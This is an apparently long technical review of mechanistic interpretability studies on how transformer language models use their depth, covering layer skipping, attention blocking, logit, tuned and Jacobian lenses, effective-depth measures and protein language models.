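In the experiment, $F$ is the model's output for the answer tokens and $x$ is the state at a given position and layer. The scores dropped in the second half of the Llama models, and so did the erasure effects. These maps come from individual prompts, so on their own they are more illustrations than statistical evidence. Hu and colleagues repeated both methods on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and also found a marked decline in the second half, at a similar relative depth in models of every size.

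### Blocking attention in arithmetic

Researchers can also stop the current column from reading the earlier columns, rather than change what those columns contain. In their last manipulation, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed attention from every layer from layer *k* upwards and kept only the feed-forward parts. On the capitals, SQuAD and summarisation tasks, this had an effect similar to shuffling the vectors. On arithmetic, accuracy fell to chance for every *k* they tried.

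They suggest that the model has to use attention all the way to the top layer because every token in a sum is critical, but their noise results don't fit this explanation. Llemma performed normally when the earlier positions contained only noise in the top 10% of layers, so it didn't need information from those positions there. Dropping attention in the same layers still destroyed its answers, so the cause must be something other than missing information from earlier tokens. One candidate is that attention at a position also reads that position's own state, which the model loses too when attention is dropped.

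Later work on a different model is also evidence against the idea that arithmetic needs attention throughout the layers. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied three-digit addition in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and represents each possible answer as a single token. Yan copied states from one sum into another, for example from 251 + 400 into 120 + 303, and checked whether the answer changed from 423 to 651. Copying only the last token's state never changed the answer up to layer 16 and always did from layer 17. Copying the states of all the other tokens instead changed the answer about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards.

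When Yan then removed attention from layers 18 to 32, the model still solved at least 99.9% of the problems it normally got right. When layer 17's attention was removed as well, it solved almost none of them. (Yan's text puts the boundary one layer lower, but both sets of figures show it at layer 17.) In this task, almost half of the layers don't need to read any earlier token.

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai et al., 2025) had already found nearly the same boundary in the same model, and also tested how much information the earlier tokens need from one another. It used problems of the form *A* + *B* + *C* and replaced each token's state at an intermediate layer with an average over many problems that had the same token in the same position but other numbers elsewhere. In 42 + 20 + 15, the averaged state at "20" would still encode the number 20 and the fact that the problem is a sum of three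 numbers, but nothing about 42.

This replacement did little harm through about the first 15 layers. After that, only the last token needed to attend to the others, and only in layers 16 and 17. With all these restrictions, the model still correctly answered 99.5% of the problems it had originally got right. The figure was lower for some other problems, at 71% for multiplication and only 31% for *A* − *B* + *C*, which the full model usually got wrong anyway.

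So for these sums, the earlier columns don't need to combine the numbers, but they still need their lower layers. The model failed when Mamidanna and colleagues passed each embedding straight to layer 16, or let each token attend only to itself. They think this was most likely because the resulting states were too unlike those from training, but the lower layers may also do useful processing on each number separately.

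When Mamidanna and colleagues blocked access to earlier tokens, they had to let every token keep its access to the first token of the text, a marker with no content, because removing that access severely damaged the model. Attention heads with no relevant token to attend to tend to put their weight on this marker, and without it the weight has to go elsewhere. Blocking every earlier token can therefore damage a model without showing that it needed any information from them.

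### When upper layers still read the context

Tests of factual recall point to a similar range of layers as the swap between Italy and France. *Evolution of LLM Stages* (Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues) blocked the final tokens from reading the subject of a factual prompt, one region of layers at a time. In models of every size tested, accuracy fell most when the blocking was between about 40% and 70% of depth. *KVComm* (2025) removed or kept the states of single tokens in two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and found that the last token's state mattered most in the later layers.

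In translation, the depth of processing required can differ between parts of one prompt. In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) gave models several translated sentences as examples, followed by a new sentence to translate. They blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. The 32-layer Llama 7B stopped needing the examples at about layer 14 when translating into English and layer 18 when translating into French. GPT-Neo 2.7B, also with 32 layers, needed them until about layer 25.

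When Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the sentence to be translated, Llama and GPT-Neo never fully recovered, no matter which layer the blocking started from. The examples only have to establish the task, which the model can identify once, but it must draw on new words from the source sentence at every step. Some of the damage may have come from blocking the first token, if the blocking covered it, but the difference between blocking only the examples and also blocking the source sentence is large.

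Longer chains of reasoning may also require models to read from earlier tokens across more layers. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that end with a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". They changed one relation in the story, then restored the original state at one position and layer to see whether the original answer came back. Models generally used more layers to move information between tokens when the chain of relations was longer, which partly conflicts with the fixed depth that Csordás and colleagues found. The movement tended to start at lower layers in longer stories, so the result does not by itself imply that the top layers do more computation for later tokens.

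The strongest evidence for late reading comes from copying. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, to repeat a name from the prompt, as in "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" They used 100 names and blocked attention to the name in eight consecutive layers at a time. To avoid shifting attention to other tokens, they set the weights on the name to zero after the model had calculated all the weights, without changing the others.

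Blocking layers in the first half of the model from reading the name caused few or no failures. Blocking layers in the second half caused many, especially just past the middle and near the end. In the reverse test, the model never produced the name when only layers in the first half could read it, but almost always did when a large enough group of layers in the second half could. A model that stopped reading its context at half depth would therefore fail at this task.

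This contradicts a strict version of the two-stage picture, in which upper layers work only on what the current column already holds, but it is consistent with the finding that upper layers write little for later positions. Layer 30's keys and values at "Einstein" are computed from the residual stream there, which includes the name's embedding and whatever the lowest layers added. A head in layer 30 can therefore copy the name even if layers 19 to 29 wrote nothing useful in that column. Freezing the name's column at half depth would test this directly, which blocking attention cannot do.

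Another result from He and colleagues suggests that the lower layers write information that later positions use. When they stopped the tokens around the name from reading it, the model often gave a different version of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell", and on some prompts a wrong one. For the two kinds of prompt with the most failures, letting those tokens read the name in just two lower layers, 5 and 6, restored much of the exact copying. The surrounding tokens mostly did not store the name themselves, but they seem to have helped later positions find it.

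Late reading also occurs in other architectures. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined a 32-layer hybrid model that combines ordinary attention with linear attention, a cheaper form that compresses the past into a fixed-size summary. The study removed all the layers above a given point and took the prediction from the last remaining layer. Accuracy at retrieving an item from the prompt stayed at chance until layer 19, an ordinary attention layer, which raised it from 0 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is the full model's accuracy. Removing layers also removes the steps that turn a retrieved item into a prediction, so lower layers may have retrieved information in a form that the output step could not yet use.

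Most of these experiments damage the prompt and score a short answer. Tokens that the model has just generated may need more processing than prompt tokens. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) withholds the prompt's upper-layer states to save computation. When generated tokens also could not read one another in the upper layers, the average benchmark score fell from 51.2 to 47.2. That test removed late reading and late writing together, so the loss could come from either.

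## What do the upper layers do?

The layer-skipping results show that the upper layers matter mainly for the current prediction, but they don't show how those layers contribute to it. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper layers refine the next token's probabilities using information already in the column. Researchers test this by examining the state as it moves up the column.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

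A transformer applies its output step only once, after the last layer. But all the layers add to the same stream, so the step also works on the state after any layer *l*:

$$q_t^{l}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{l})\,W^{\mathrm{out}}\big)$$

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Logits are the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if all the layers above *l* added nothing at that position.

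In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the lens returned nonsense or very simple guesses in the lowest layers. By the middle layers it often returned a good guess, which the higher layers improved. For example, when the text broke off after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first returned "oreceptor", then the correct "oregressive" in higher layers.

To measure how close such a readout $q$ is to the model's final distribution $p$, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

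$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it is large if the readout gives little probability to tokens that the final distribution favours. A cruder measure is the overlap between the most probable tokens in each distribution. Csordás and colleagues used the top five, but the top two are enough for an invented example with a vocabulary of four tokens:

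| Next token after "located in" | Readout at a lower layer | Readout at a higher layer | Final distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Manhattan | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| the | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| a | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| KL divergence from the final distribution | 0.875 bits | 0.25 bits | 0 |
| Overlap of the top two | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The higher readout has the right two candidates in the wrong order. The overlap misses this error, but the KL divergence does not.

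In Llama 3.1 70B, the KL divergence started to fall and the top-five overlap started to rise sharply around the middle of the model, close to where skipping a layer stops affecting later positions. *From Words to Amino Acids* reports the same general trend with depth in models of protein sequences.

"Refining" may be too weak a word for what the upper layers do, because the readout only begins to converge in the middle of the network. If the lower half had already formed the prediction, the divergence should be low by that point, and the upper layers would have only small corrections to make. Either much of the choice of the next token happens in the upper layers, or the lower layers have already narrowed the choice in a form that the output step cannot decode.

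Upper layers sometimes add something new. In one of the GPT-2 examples, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the lens did not rank it highly until the very last layers. This fits the finding of He and colleagues that late attention layers can copy a name from the prompt.

### When the output step cannot read the state

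The logit lens works well only if intermediate layers encode tokens the same way as the last layer, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. Suppose one layer swapped the first two numbers in the residual stream and the last layer swapped them back. The model would lose no information, but the lens would decode every layer in between with those two numbers in the wrong order.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that this kind of problem is common. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens gave no plausible predictions before layer 21. It also favoured some vocabulary items over others regardless of context. When Belrose and colleagues averaged each item's probability over a large sample of text, the averages for most layers differed from the model's final averages by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure,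 the outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Their solution, the tuned lens, translates each state before applying the output step:

$$q_t^{l}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_t^{l}+b_l)\,W^{\mathrm{out}}\big)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained these translators to minimize the KL divergence from the final distribution. In the swapping example, training would produce an $A_l$ that swaps the two numbers back.

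The choice of lens can greatly affect how early the model's final top token can be detected. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained lenses of this kind for eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the trained lens already gave the final token at between a fifth and a third of positions, and this share rose to about 56% in the long middle part of the models. The logit lens gave it at only about 1% of positions in the early layers, 3 to 10% in the middle part, and 30 to 50% in roughly the last fifth of the layers.

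In these models, much of the late improvement in the logit lens comes from a change of encoding. The upper layers rewrite a candidate that was already present into a form that the output step can decode. The model cannot produce the token without this step, but it is different from working out which token should come next.

A trained lens can also make a prediction seem to exist earlier than it does. The state after layer 1 contains little more than the current token and some of its context. A linear map can learn to output "States" from "United" alone, whether or not the model has begun to make that prediction.

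In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Higher layers replaced almost 80% of these early choices. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine" and attribute the guesses to the model. But a lens trained to minimise KL divergence should also favour common tokens when a state contains little usable information, so some of the guesses may come from the lens. To check this, Gupta and colleagues varied the lens, and they concluded that the readouts do reflect information in the early layers.

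Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the same features as the lens. They removed from the states the directions that most affected the lens, and this tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. The result makes the tuned lens more credible. However, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) points out that both lenses test how accessible a prediction is to a readout, not which layers compute it.

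### How much a layer adds, and in which direction

Csordás and colleagues also measured the layers' contributions directly, with no lens involved. One measure is the length of a contribution relative to the stream it joins. The other is the cosine similarity between the two, which depends only on their directions:

$$\text{relative size}=\frac{\lVert c_t^{l}\rVert_2}{\lVert h_t^{l-1}\rVert_2},\qquad \text{cosine}=\frac{c_t^{l}\cdot h_t^{l-1}}{\lVert c_t^{l}\rVert_2\,\lVert h_t^{l-1}\rVert_2}$$

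For a stream of (3, 4), which has length 5, three possible contributions would score as follows.

| Contribution | Relative size | Cosine | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 1 | strengthens what is there |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | writes something new |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.2 | −1 | erases what is there |

In Llama 3.1 70B, the average size of a layer's addition relative to the residual stream was fairly steady through the lower half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. This fits the view that upper layers bring in less from other token positions, although a small addition can still matter. Some decline is expected in any case because the stream's norm grows with depth.

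The average cosine was near zero in the first layer, which Csordás and colleagues think mainly brings in context from neighbouring tokens. It was mostly positive in the next layers, then mostly negative for the rest of the lower half. It switched abruptly to positive around the middle, at about the same depth as the drop in size. The pattern was similar in the other Llama and Qwen 3 models they tested. They interpret this to mean that layers in the lower half largely erase features, while layers in the upper half strengthen features already present.

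An upper layer can change the current prediction only through the part of its contribution that points in a different direction from the stream, because the output step normalises the length away. For example, adding (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4) gives (3.6, 4.8), which is longer but points in the same direction, so the probabilities stay the same. A positive cosine therefore cannot by itself explain how the upper layers change the prediction. The part that points in a different direction may strengthen some features relative to others, but the average cosine doesn't show which ones.

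Csordás and colleagues caution that if a layer erases and writes at the same time, the writing may not show up in the cosine. For example, a layer that made the last two contributions in the table together would add (−1.4, −0.2), whose cosine is −0.71. This looks like erasing, although the layer has also written something new.

The other caveat is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than the stream has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Suppose the stream contains only a feature in the direction (1, 0), and a layer writes a different feature in the direction (0.5, 0.87). The cosine between them is 0.5, so the layer appears to strengthen the old feature even though it wrote a new one. The sign change is therefore good evidence that the layers' behaviour changes around the middle, but weaker evidence that it changes from erasing to strengthening.

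Lombardo and colleagues found that contributions were nearly at right angles to the stream throughout their models, though least so in the final part. This is consistent with the sign change because they averaged the absolute value of the cosine, which treats −0.1 and 0.1 as the same.

### From candidates to a final ranking

Other studies have tried to divide the work of the later layers more finely. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The lowest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build up features of the text. From about halfway, the model converts these features into candidates for the next token ("prediction ensembling"). The last few layers then adjust the probabilities ("residual sharpening").

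Lad and colleagues' evidence for the last two stages came partly from individual neurons in the feed-forward parts. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix shows how the neuron directly affects the score of every token. They looked for "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, and "suppression neurons", which strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint, were most common at about 85% of depth and then became rarer. Suppression neurons were most common in the final layers, where they outnumbered prediction neurons.

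The rise in prediction neurons coincided with a faster fall in the logit lens's KL divergence. The two results aren't fully independent, because both use the output matrix. Neither method would detect a neuron that affects the output in some other encoding.

Lad and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several prediction or suppression neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This supports the idea that many neurons each contribute a little to the choice of next token.

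In some Pythia models, the readout became less certain during suppression in the last layers, which suggests that these layers also correct overconfidence. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that the model may process some kinds of token differently.

When a question has only a few possible answers, it is easier to see the candidates emerge before the model chooses between them. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that options A, B, C and D reached the top ranks of the tuned lens's predictions within roughly the first half of the model. Their order kept changing in the higher layers.

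They checked this by saving Pythia-6.9B's state at the position where it was about to answer "positive" or "negative" to a sentiment question, then inserting that state at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it below a certain depth, the model still answered with one of the four letters, so the higher layers must have collected the options from the prompt again. Above that depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The transition matched the one in the lens readouts, although the experiment did not use the lens. The result shows the depth at which the set of candidates becomes fixed. It does not show that the remaining layers "reason" about the options, as Gupta and colleagues put it, because a simple comparison of scores would give the same result.

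The number of layers this takes depends on the token. In answers such as "New York City", the first token took more layers to reach the top ranks than later tokens did. Function words and punctuation generally reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did.

Lombardo and colleagues divide the process into three phases based on their trained lenses. For each layer, they found the directions in the stream that its lens corrected most strongly, and compared these directions between neighbouring layers. The similarity rose in the first phase, stayed roughly level in the second and fell in the third. On average, the phases took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. In their account, the model assembles a set of candidates in the first phase, raises one above the others in the second, and in the third puts that candidate in a form the output step can use. In deeper models, the middle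 phase was longer, while the other two took up roughly the same number of layers as in shallower models.

This result does not rule out a change at half depth, which would fall in the middle of the second phase. The method could not have detected such a change because it searched for exactly two boundaries, one in each half of the model. Lombardo and colleagues also made no interventions, and they acknowledge that their evidence for what each phase does is correlational.

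After the top token is fixed, later layers still affect the rest of the ranking. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news text. They defined the saturation layer of the *k*-th token as the layer after which the token in rank *k* no longer changes. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third place at layer 46. On average, the top five ranks settled in order from first to fifth, although many individual positions in the text did not follow this order exactly. The analysis included only positions where the top token settled within the first 85% of the layers, so that enough layers remained to study.

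Lioubashevski and colleagues suggest that the model works through the ranks as a series of separate tasks. A simple classifier could tell from a state alone which rank the model was "working on", with 91% accuracy where chance was 20%. However, they found much the same ordering, up to the fourth rank, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, and a classifier there reached 86% accuracy where chance was 33%. Training can't explain the order in that model. The order could arise simply because the highest scores tend to be further apart, so small later additions are less likely to change their ranking. The finding shows that the upper layers continue to adjust probabilities when the most likely token is no longer in doubt, but it's weak evidence for a learned procedure.

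### Content that has nothing to do with the next token

The logit and tuned lenses describe every state as a prediction of the next token, so they tend to miss anything else a column contains. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed a different lens for Anthropic's Claude models. It asks which words a state makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later. They measured how a tiny change in the state at position *t* and layer *l* affects the final states at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

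$$J_l=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{l}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens uses this average, a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian, in place of the tuned lens's $A_l$, and it has no $b_l$.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the position of "ook" in "crookedly", the lens returned "orange" and "lemon" across a range of layers. It returned "edly", the next token, only in the final layers. In another version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The lens returned "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" at successively higher layers, before it switched to "edly". The layers at this position were evidently doing computation that did not help to predict the next token.

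Several statistics based on the Jacobian lens placed the range with such content between about 38% and 92% of depth. Above that, the readouts closely matched the model's next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the readouts from these last layers as uninformative because they collapse towards the output. The collapse suggests that the upper layers work mainly on predicting the next token, but it is partly built into the method. The last layer's output cannot affect later positions, so at the top of the model the Jacobian lens gives the same result as the logit lens.

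These results make it unlikely that everything in the upper half of a column concerns the next token, but lower layers could have written the other content. The arithmetic example comes closest to showing that upper layers wrote some of it, because the result appears at a higher layer than the intermediate value. However, the model in that example was explicitly instructed to do two things at once, which is unusual in ordinary text.

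### From the token read to the token predicted

Lys and colleagues used the logit lens to find where a state switches from resembling the token just read to resembling the next one. Gemma-2-2B uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output step, so the lens can return either token. They counted how often each of the two tokens was among the lens's top five at each layer, using 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles.

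One of their examples contains the words "musical chord into the". At the position of "chord", the lens returned "chord" up to layer 9, "itself" from layer 11 to layer 17, and the correct next word, "into", from layer 18 onwards. At "musical", it returned "musical" up to layer 20 and "instrument" above that, which is a plausible next word, though the actual one is "chord". The switch from the current token to a prediction of the next one therefore happens at different depths for different tokens, and there are often layers in between where the readout matches neither.

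To locate the switch without a top-five cutoff, Lys and colleagues also measured how far the state had moved from the embedding of the token read, $e_t$, towards that of the next token:

$$s=\frac{(h_t^{l}-e_t)\cdot(e_{t+1}-e_t)}{\lVert e_{t+1}-e_t\rVert_2^{2}}$$

The score is 0 at the current token's embedding and 1 at the next token's. With embeddings of (1, 0) for "in" and (0, 1) for "New", a state of (0.4, 0.8) scores 0.7. By these measures, the transition occurs around layer 17 in Gemma-2-2B and at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous because a state at right angles to both embeddings also scores 0.5 if the embeddings have the same length. The middle of the transition may therefore consist of states that resemble neither token.

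Not all models show this switch. In GPT-2, *interpreting GPT* found that readouts almost never looked like the input, even in the early layers. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, however, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's top token was often the one the model had just read in more than half of the layers.

Lys and colleagues suspected that leftover information about the current token interferes with the prediction. They trained 12-layer models with about 150 million parameters and weakened the residual connection around one layer. When the model could learn where to do this, benchmark scores rose by less than one point, for example from 34.74 to 35.50 on OpenWebText. Among the fixed positions they tried, the first layer gave a consistent improvement. That is hard to explain if the interference comes from information left over after the model switches, deep in its layers, from the current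 token to the next one.

The switch describes the state of a single column, so it is also separate from the shift in which positions use a layer's output, and either can happen without the other. Suppose the state at "in" already decodes to "New" when layer 20 adds the fact that the full name is "New York". If a head at the next position reads this and uses it to predict "York", layer 20 has done future-token computation after the switch. Or suppose layer 5 adds a feature at "in" that only the higher layers of the same column use, to predict "New". Layer 5 then contributes only to the current prediction, even though the state still decodes to "in".

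## Where does the shift fall, and does it move with the model or the task?

In Llama 3.1 70B, later positions make little use of the output of most layers above the middle. Csordás and colleagues repeated the skipping experiment on six other models, skipping each layer only up to a split position in a maths problem and measuring the effect on later positions.

### Other Llama and Qwen models

| Model | Layers | Effect on later positions of skipping a layer |
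|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | strong for the lower half, weak for the upper half |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | strong for the lower half, weak for the upper half |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 80 | the same contrast, but all layers affect later predictions somewhat more than in the base model |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | the same contrast, but less pronounced |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40 | the same contrast, but less pronounced |
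| Qwen 3 32B | 64 | weak for late layers; lower layers mainly affect layers from about 40 upwards |

In the Llama models, the boundary stays near half depth, so it moves from about layer 16 in the smallest model to about layer 63 in the largest. It would stay at the same layer in every model if a token needed a fixed number of processing steps before later positions could use it.

Qwen 3 32B is the exception. As in the other models, skipping its late layers has little effect on later positions. But skipping a low layer also changes little at later positions until about layer 40, and from there on, skipping almost any of the lower layers has an effect. Suppose layer 10 adds information at "Garden" that the word is part of a building's name. In a Llama model, the computation at "in" could use this from layer 11 onward. In Qwen 3 32B, the information seems to stay at "Garden" until attention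 around layer 40 carries it to later positions. The local-effect maps, which test one pair of layers at a time, suggest that most of this transfer happens in a single layer.

The low layers of Qwen 3 32B also add less to the residual stream, relative to the stream's size, than its late layers do, which is the reverse of the Llama pattern. These smaller additions may partly explain why the low layers affect one another so little. Still, Qwen shows that a model can have two boundaries, one where positions start to read each other and a higher one where layers stop writing anything that other positions read.

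Qwen models also seem to read their context through more layers than Llama models. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, asked models questions about a table and blocked attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. In TAMA, a Llama model fine-tuned for tables, accuracy fell by 58.8 points with the lowest quarter blocked and by only 6.5 points with the highest blocked. In the two Qwen 2.5 models they tested, blocking any quarter severely reduced accuracy. The experiment tests whether models read from the table in late layers, but it doesn't measure how much the upper layers write at the table's own token positions.

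### Protein models

Protein language models are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids instead of words, with a vocabulary of about twenty. *From Words to Amino Acids* covers 26 versions across seven families. Only the ProGen2 and ProGen3 families predict from left to right, so the original skipping procedure works for them unchanged. The other five learn to fill in hidden amino acids from the context on both sides, so "later position" has no useful meaning for them. For these models, the researchers hid 15% of each sequence, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect at hidden positions where they had not skipped it.

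The familiar pattern appeared in nearly all the families. In ESM2, a widely used family of protein models, it was faint at 35 million parameters, clear at 150 million and strongest at 15 billion, where skipping many of the layers in the second half changed little at other positions. So the shift requires neither human language nor a model that reads from left to right. The pattern also grew clearer with size in ProGen2, but not in ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token.

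The models that fill in hidden amino acids had a second region of weak effects, in their early layers. In ESM3, which takes both the sequence and the three-dimensional structure of a protein, that region covered much of the first half. When the researchers used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations, the predictions improved little over the first 60% of ESM3's layers. Over the same range, the model's states for a protein's sequence closely resembled its states for the same protein's structure. The researchers suggest that the early layers mostly bring the two kinds of input into a common form. DPLM2 also handles both but had no such early stage, so two kinds of input are not enough to produce ESM3's pattern. DPLM2 may differ because it started from a model already trained on sequences.

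### Measuring effective depth with one number

Heat maps are hard to compare across a dozen models. Hu and colleagues therefore reduced each model to a single layer, its effective depth, in three ways:

- By cosine sign, it is the layer where the average similarity between contributions and the residual stream turns from negative to positive.
- By KL divergence, it is the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final output drops below half of its highest value.
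- By top-5 overlap, it is the first layer where the lens and the final output share more than 30% of their five most likely tokens.

They number layers from zero, so they calculate relative depth as

$$\text{relative depth}=\frac{\mathrm{ED}+1}{L}$$

where ED is the effective depth and *L* is the number of layers. An effective depth of 46 in a 64-layer model gives 47/64, or 0.73. These are their results for Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K. The reasoning-distilled versions are models that DeepSeek trained further on long written-out solutions from its reasoning model R1.

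| Model | Layers | Cosine sign | KL divergence | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, base (maths) | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1.5B, instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1.5B, reasoning-distilled | 28 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 7B, base (maths) | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 7B, instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 7B, reasoning-distilled | 28 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 14B, base | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
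| 14B, instruct | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 14B, reasoning-distilled | 48 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 32B, base | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 32B, instruct | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 32B, reasoning-distilled | 64 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

For the 32B base model, the three measures put the effective depth at layers 47, 58 and 60 of 64. About a quarter of the layers lie above the effective depth by the first measure, but only four do by the last. Any claim about how much of its depth a model uses therefore depends heavily on the measure.

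Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-offs. Suppose the KL divergence stays at 10 bits for the first 60% of the layers and then falls steadily to zero. The same change has a relative depth of 0.6 if the cut-off is the start of the fall, and 0.8 if it is half the maximum. Csordás and colleagues looked at where the lens curves started to move in Llama 3.1 70B, which is one reason their changes seem to line up better than those in the table.

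The lens measures also depend on how a model encodes its predictions. Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to their family stories at the point where the model had to name a relationship. In every model, kinship words such as "daughter" became very likely about two thirds of the way up the layers. The depth was similar within each model family but differed between families, with Phi-4 among the earliest and Qwen 2.5 the latest. Because the architectures are much alike, Curth and colleagues suspect that training leads some models to keep their states closer to the output encoding than others. A high lens-based depth in Qwen 2.5 may partly reflect this difference in encoding.

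Two entries in the table are unstable. The 0.07 for the smallest reasoning-distilled model means the KL divergence had already dropped below half its maximum at the second layer. A spike in the first layer alone could cause this. If the divergence is 24 bits at the first layer and 11 at the second, the measure marks the second layer, even if the divergence doesn't change again until layer 20. The same model's value is 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on competition maths. The 0.43 for the 7B maths model is a similar outlier, since its cosine value is 0.61 on both other tasks. When an average cosine stays close to zero over many layers, a tiny change can move the point where its sign flips. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

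Results from different laboratories don't match exactly either. For the 7B instruct model on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues report 0.82 by KL divergence and 0.89 by overlap, while Hu and colleagues report 0.93 and 0.96. If one study numbers layers from zero and the other from one, that could explain about 0.04 of each gap, since the model has 28 layers. Differences of a few layers between studies should therefore be given little weight.

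Hu and colleagues conclude that relative depth stays about the same as models grow, so larger models have more layers that compose no new features. The cosine measure supports this, with 11 layers above the effective depth in the 1.5B base model and 17 in the 32B one. By top-5 overlap, however, both models have four such layers.

A more basic limitation is that all three measures describe a single column and don't test whether other positions use what it computes. The values 0.73, 0.91 and 0.94 therefore don't estimate where later positions stop using a model's layers. Hu and colleagues did test this with their skipping experiments, but they did not reduce the resulting maps to a number.

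### One abrupt change or several gradual ones?

In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine changes sign suddenly, but the lens curves only begin to move at that depth and take many more layers to reach their final values. "Phase transition" is therefore a fair description of the cosine's change of sign, but not of the whole shift.

The abrupt change in the average cosine and the gradual lens curves may reflect two kinds of change. All these curves average or combine many positions, so if each position changed at its own depth, the average would move gradually even if each change were abrupt. An abrupt change in the average cosine therefore means that most positions change at nearly the same layer, as they would if each layer's weights gave it a fixed role. The gradual lens curves fit the finding that some tokens settle many layers before others.

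Researchers have found other landmarks near the middle of models. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer's states, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. The idea behind their method is that the number of neighbours around a point grows faster with distance in a higher-dimensional space. If $r_k$ is the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, the dimension is approximately

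$$d\approx\frac{\log 2}{\log\left(r_{2k}/r_k\right)}$$

Finding twice as many neighbours takes twice the distance on a line, which gives a dimension of 1, and 1.41 times the distance in a plane, which gives a dimension of 2. A distance ratio of 1.07 gives a dimension of about 10.

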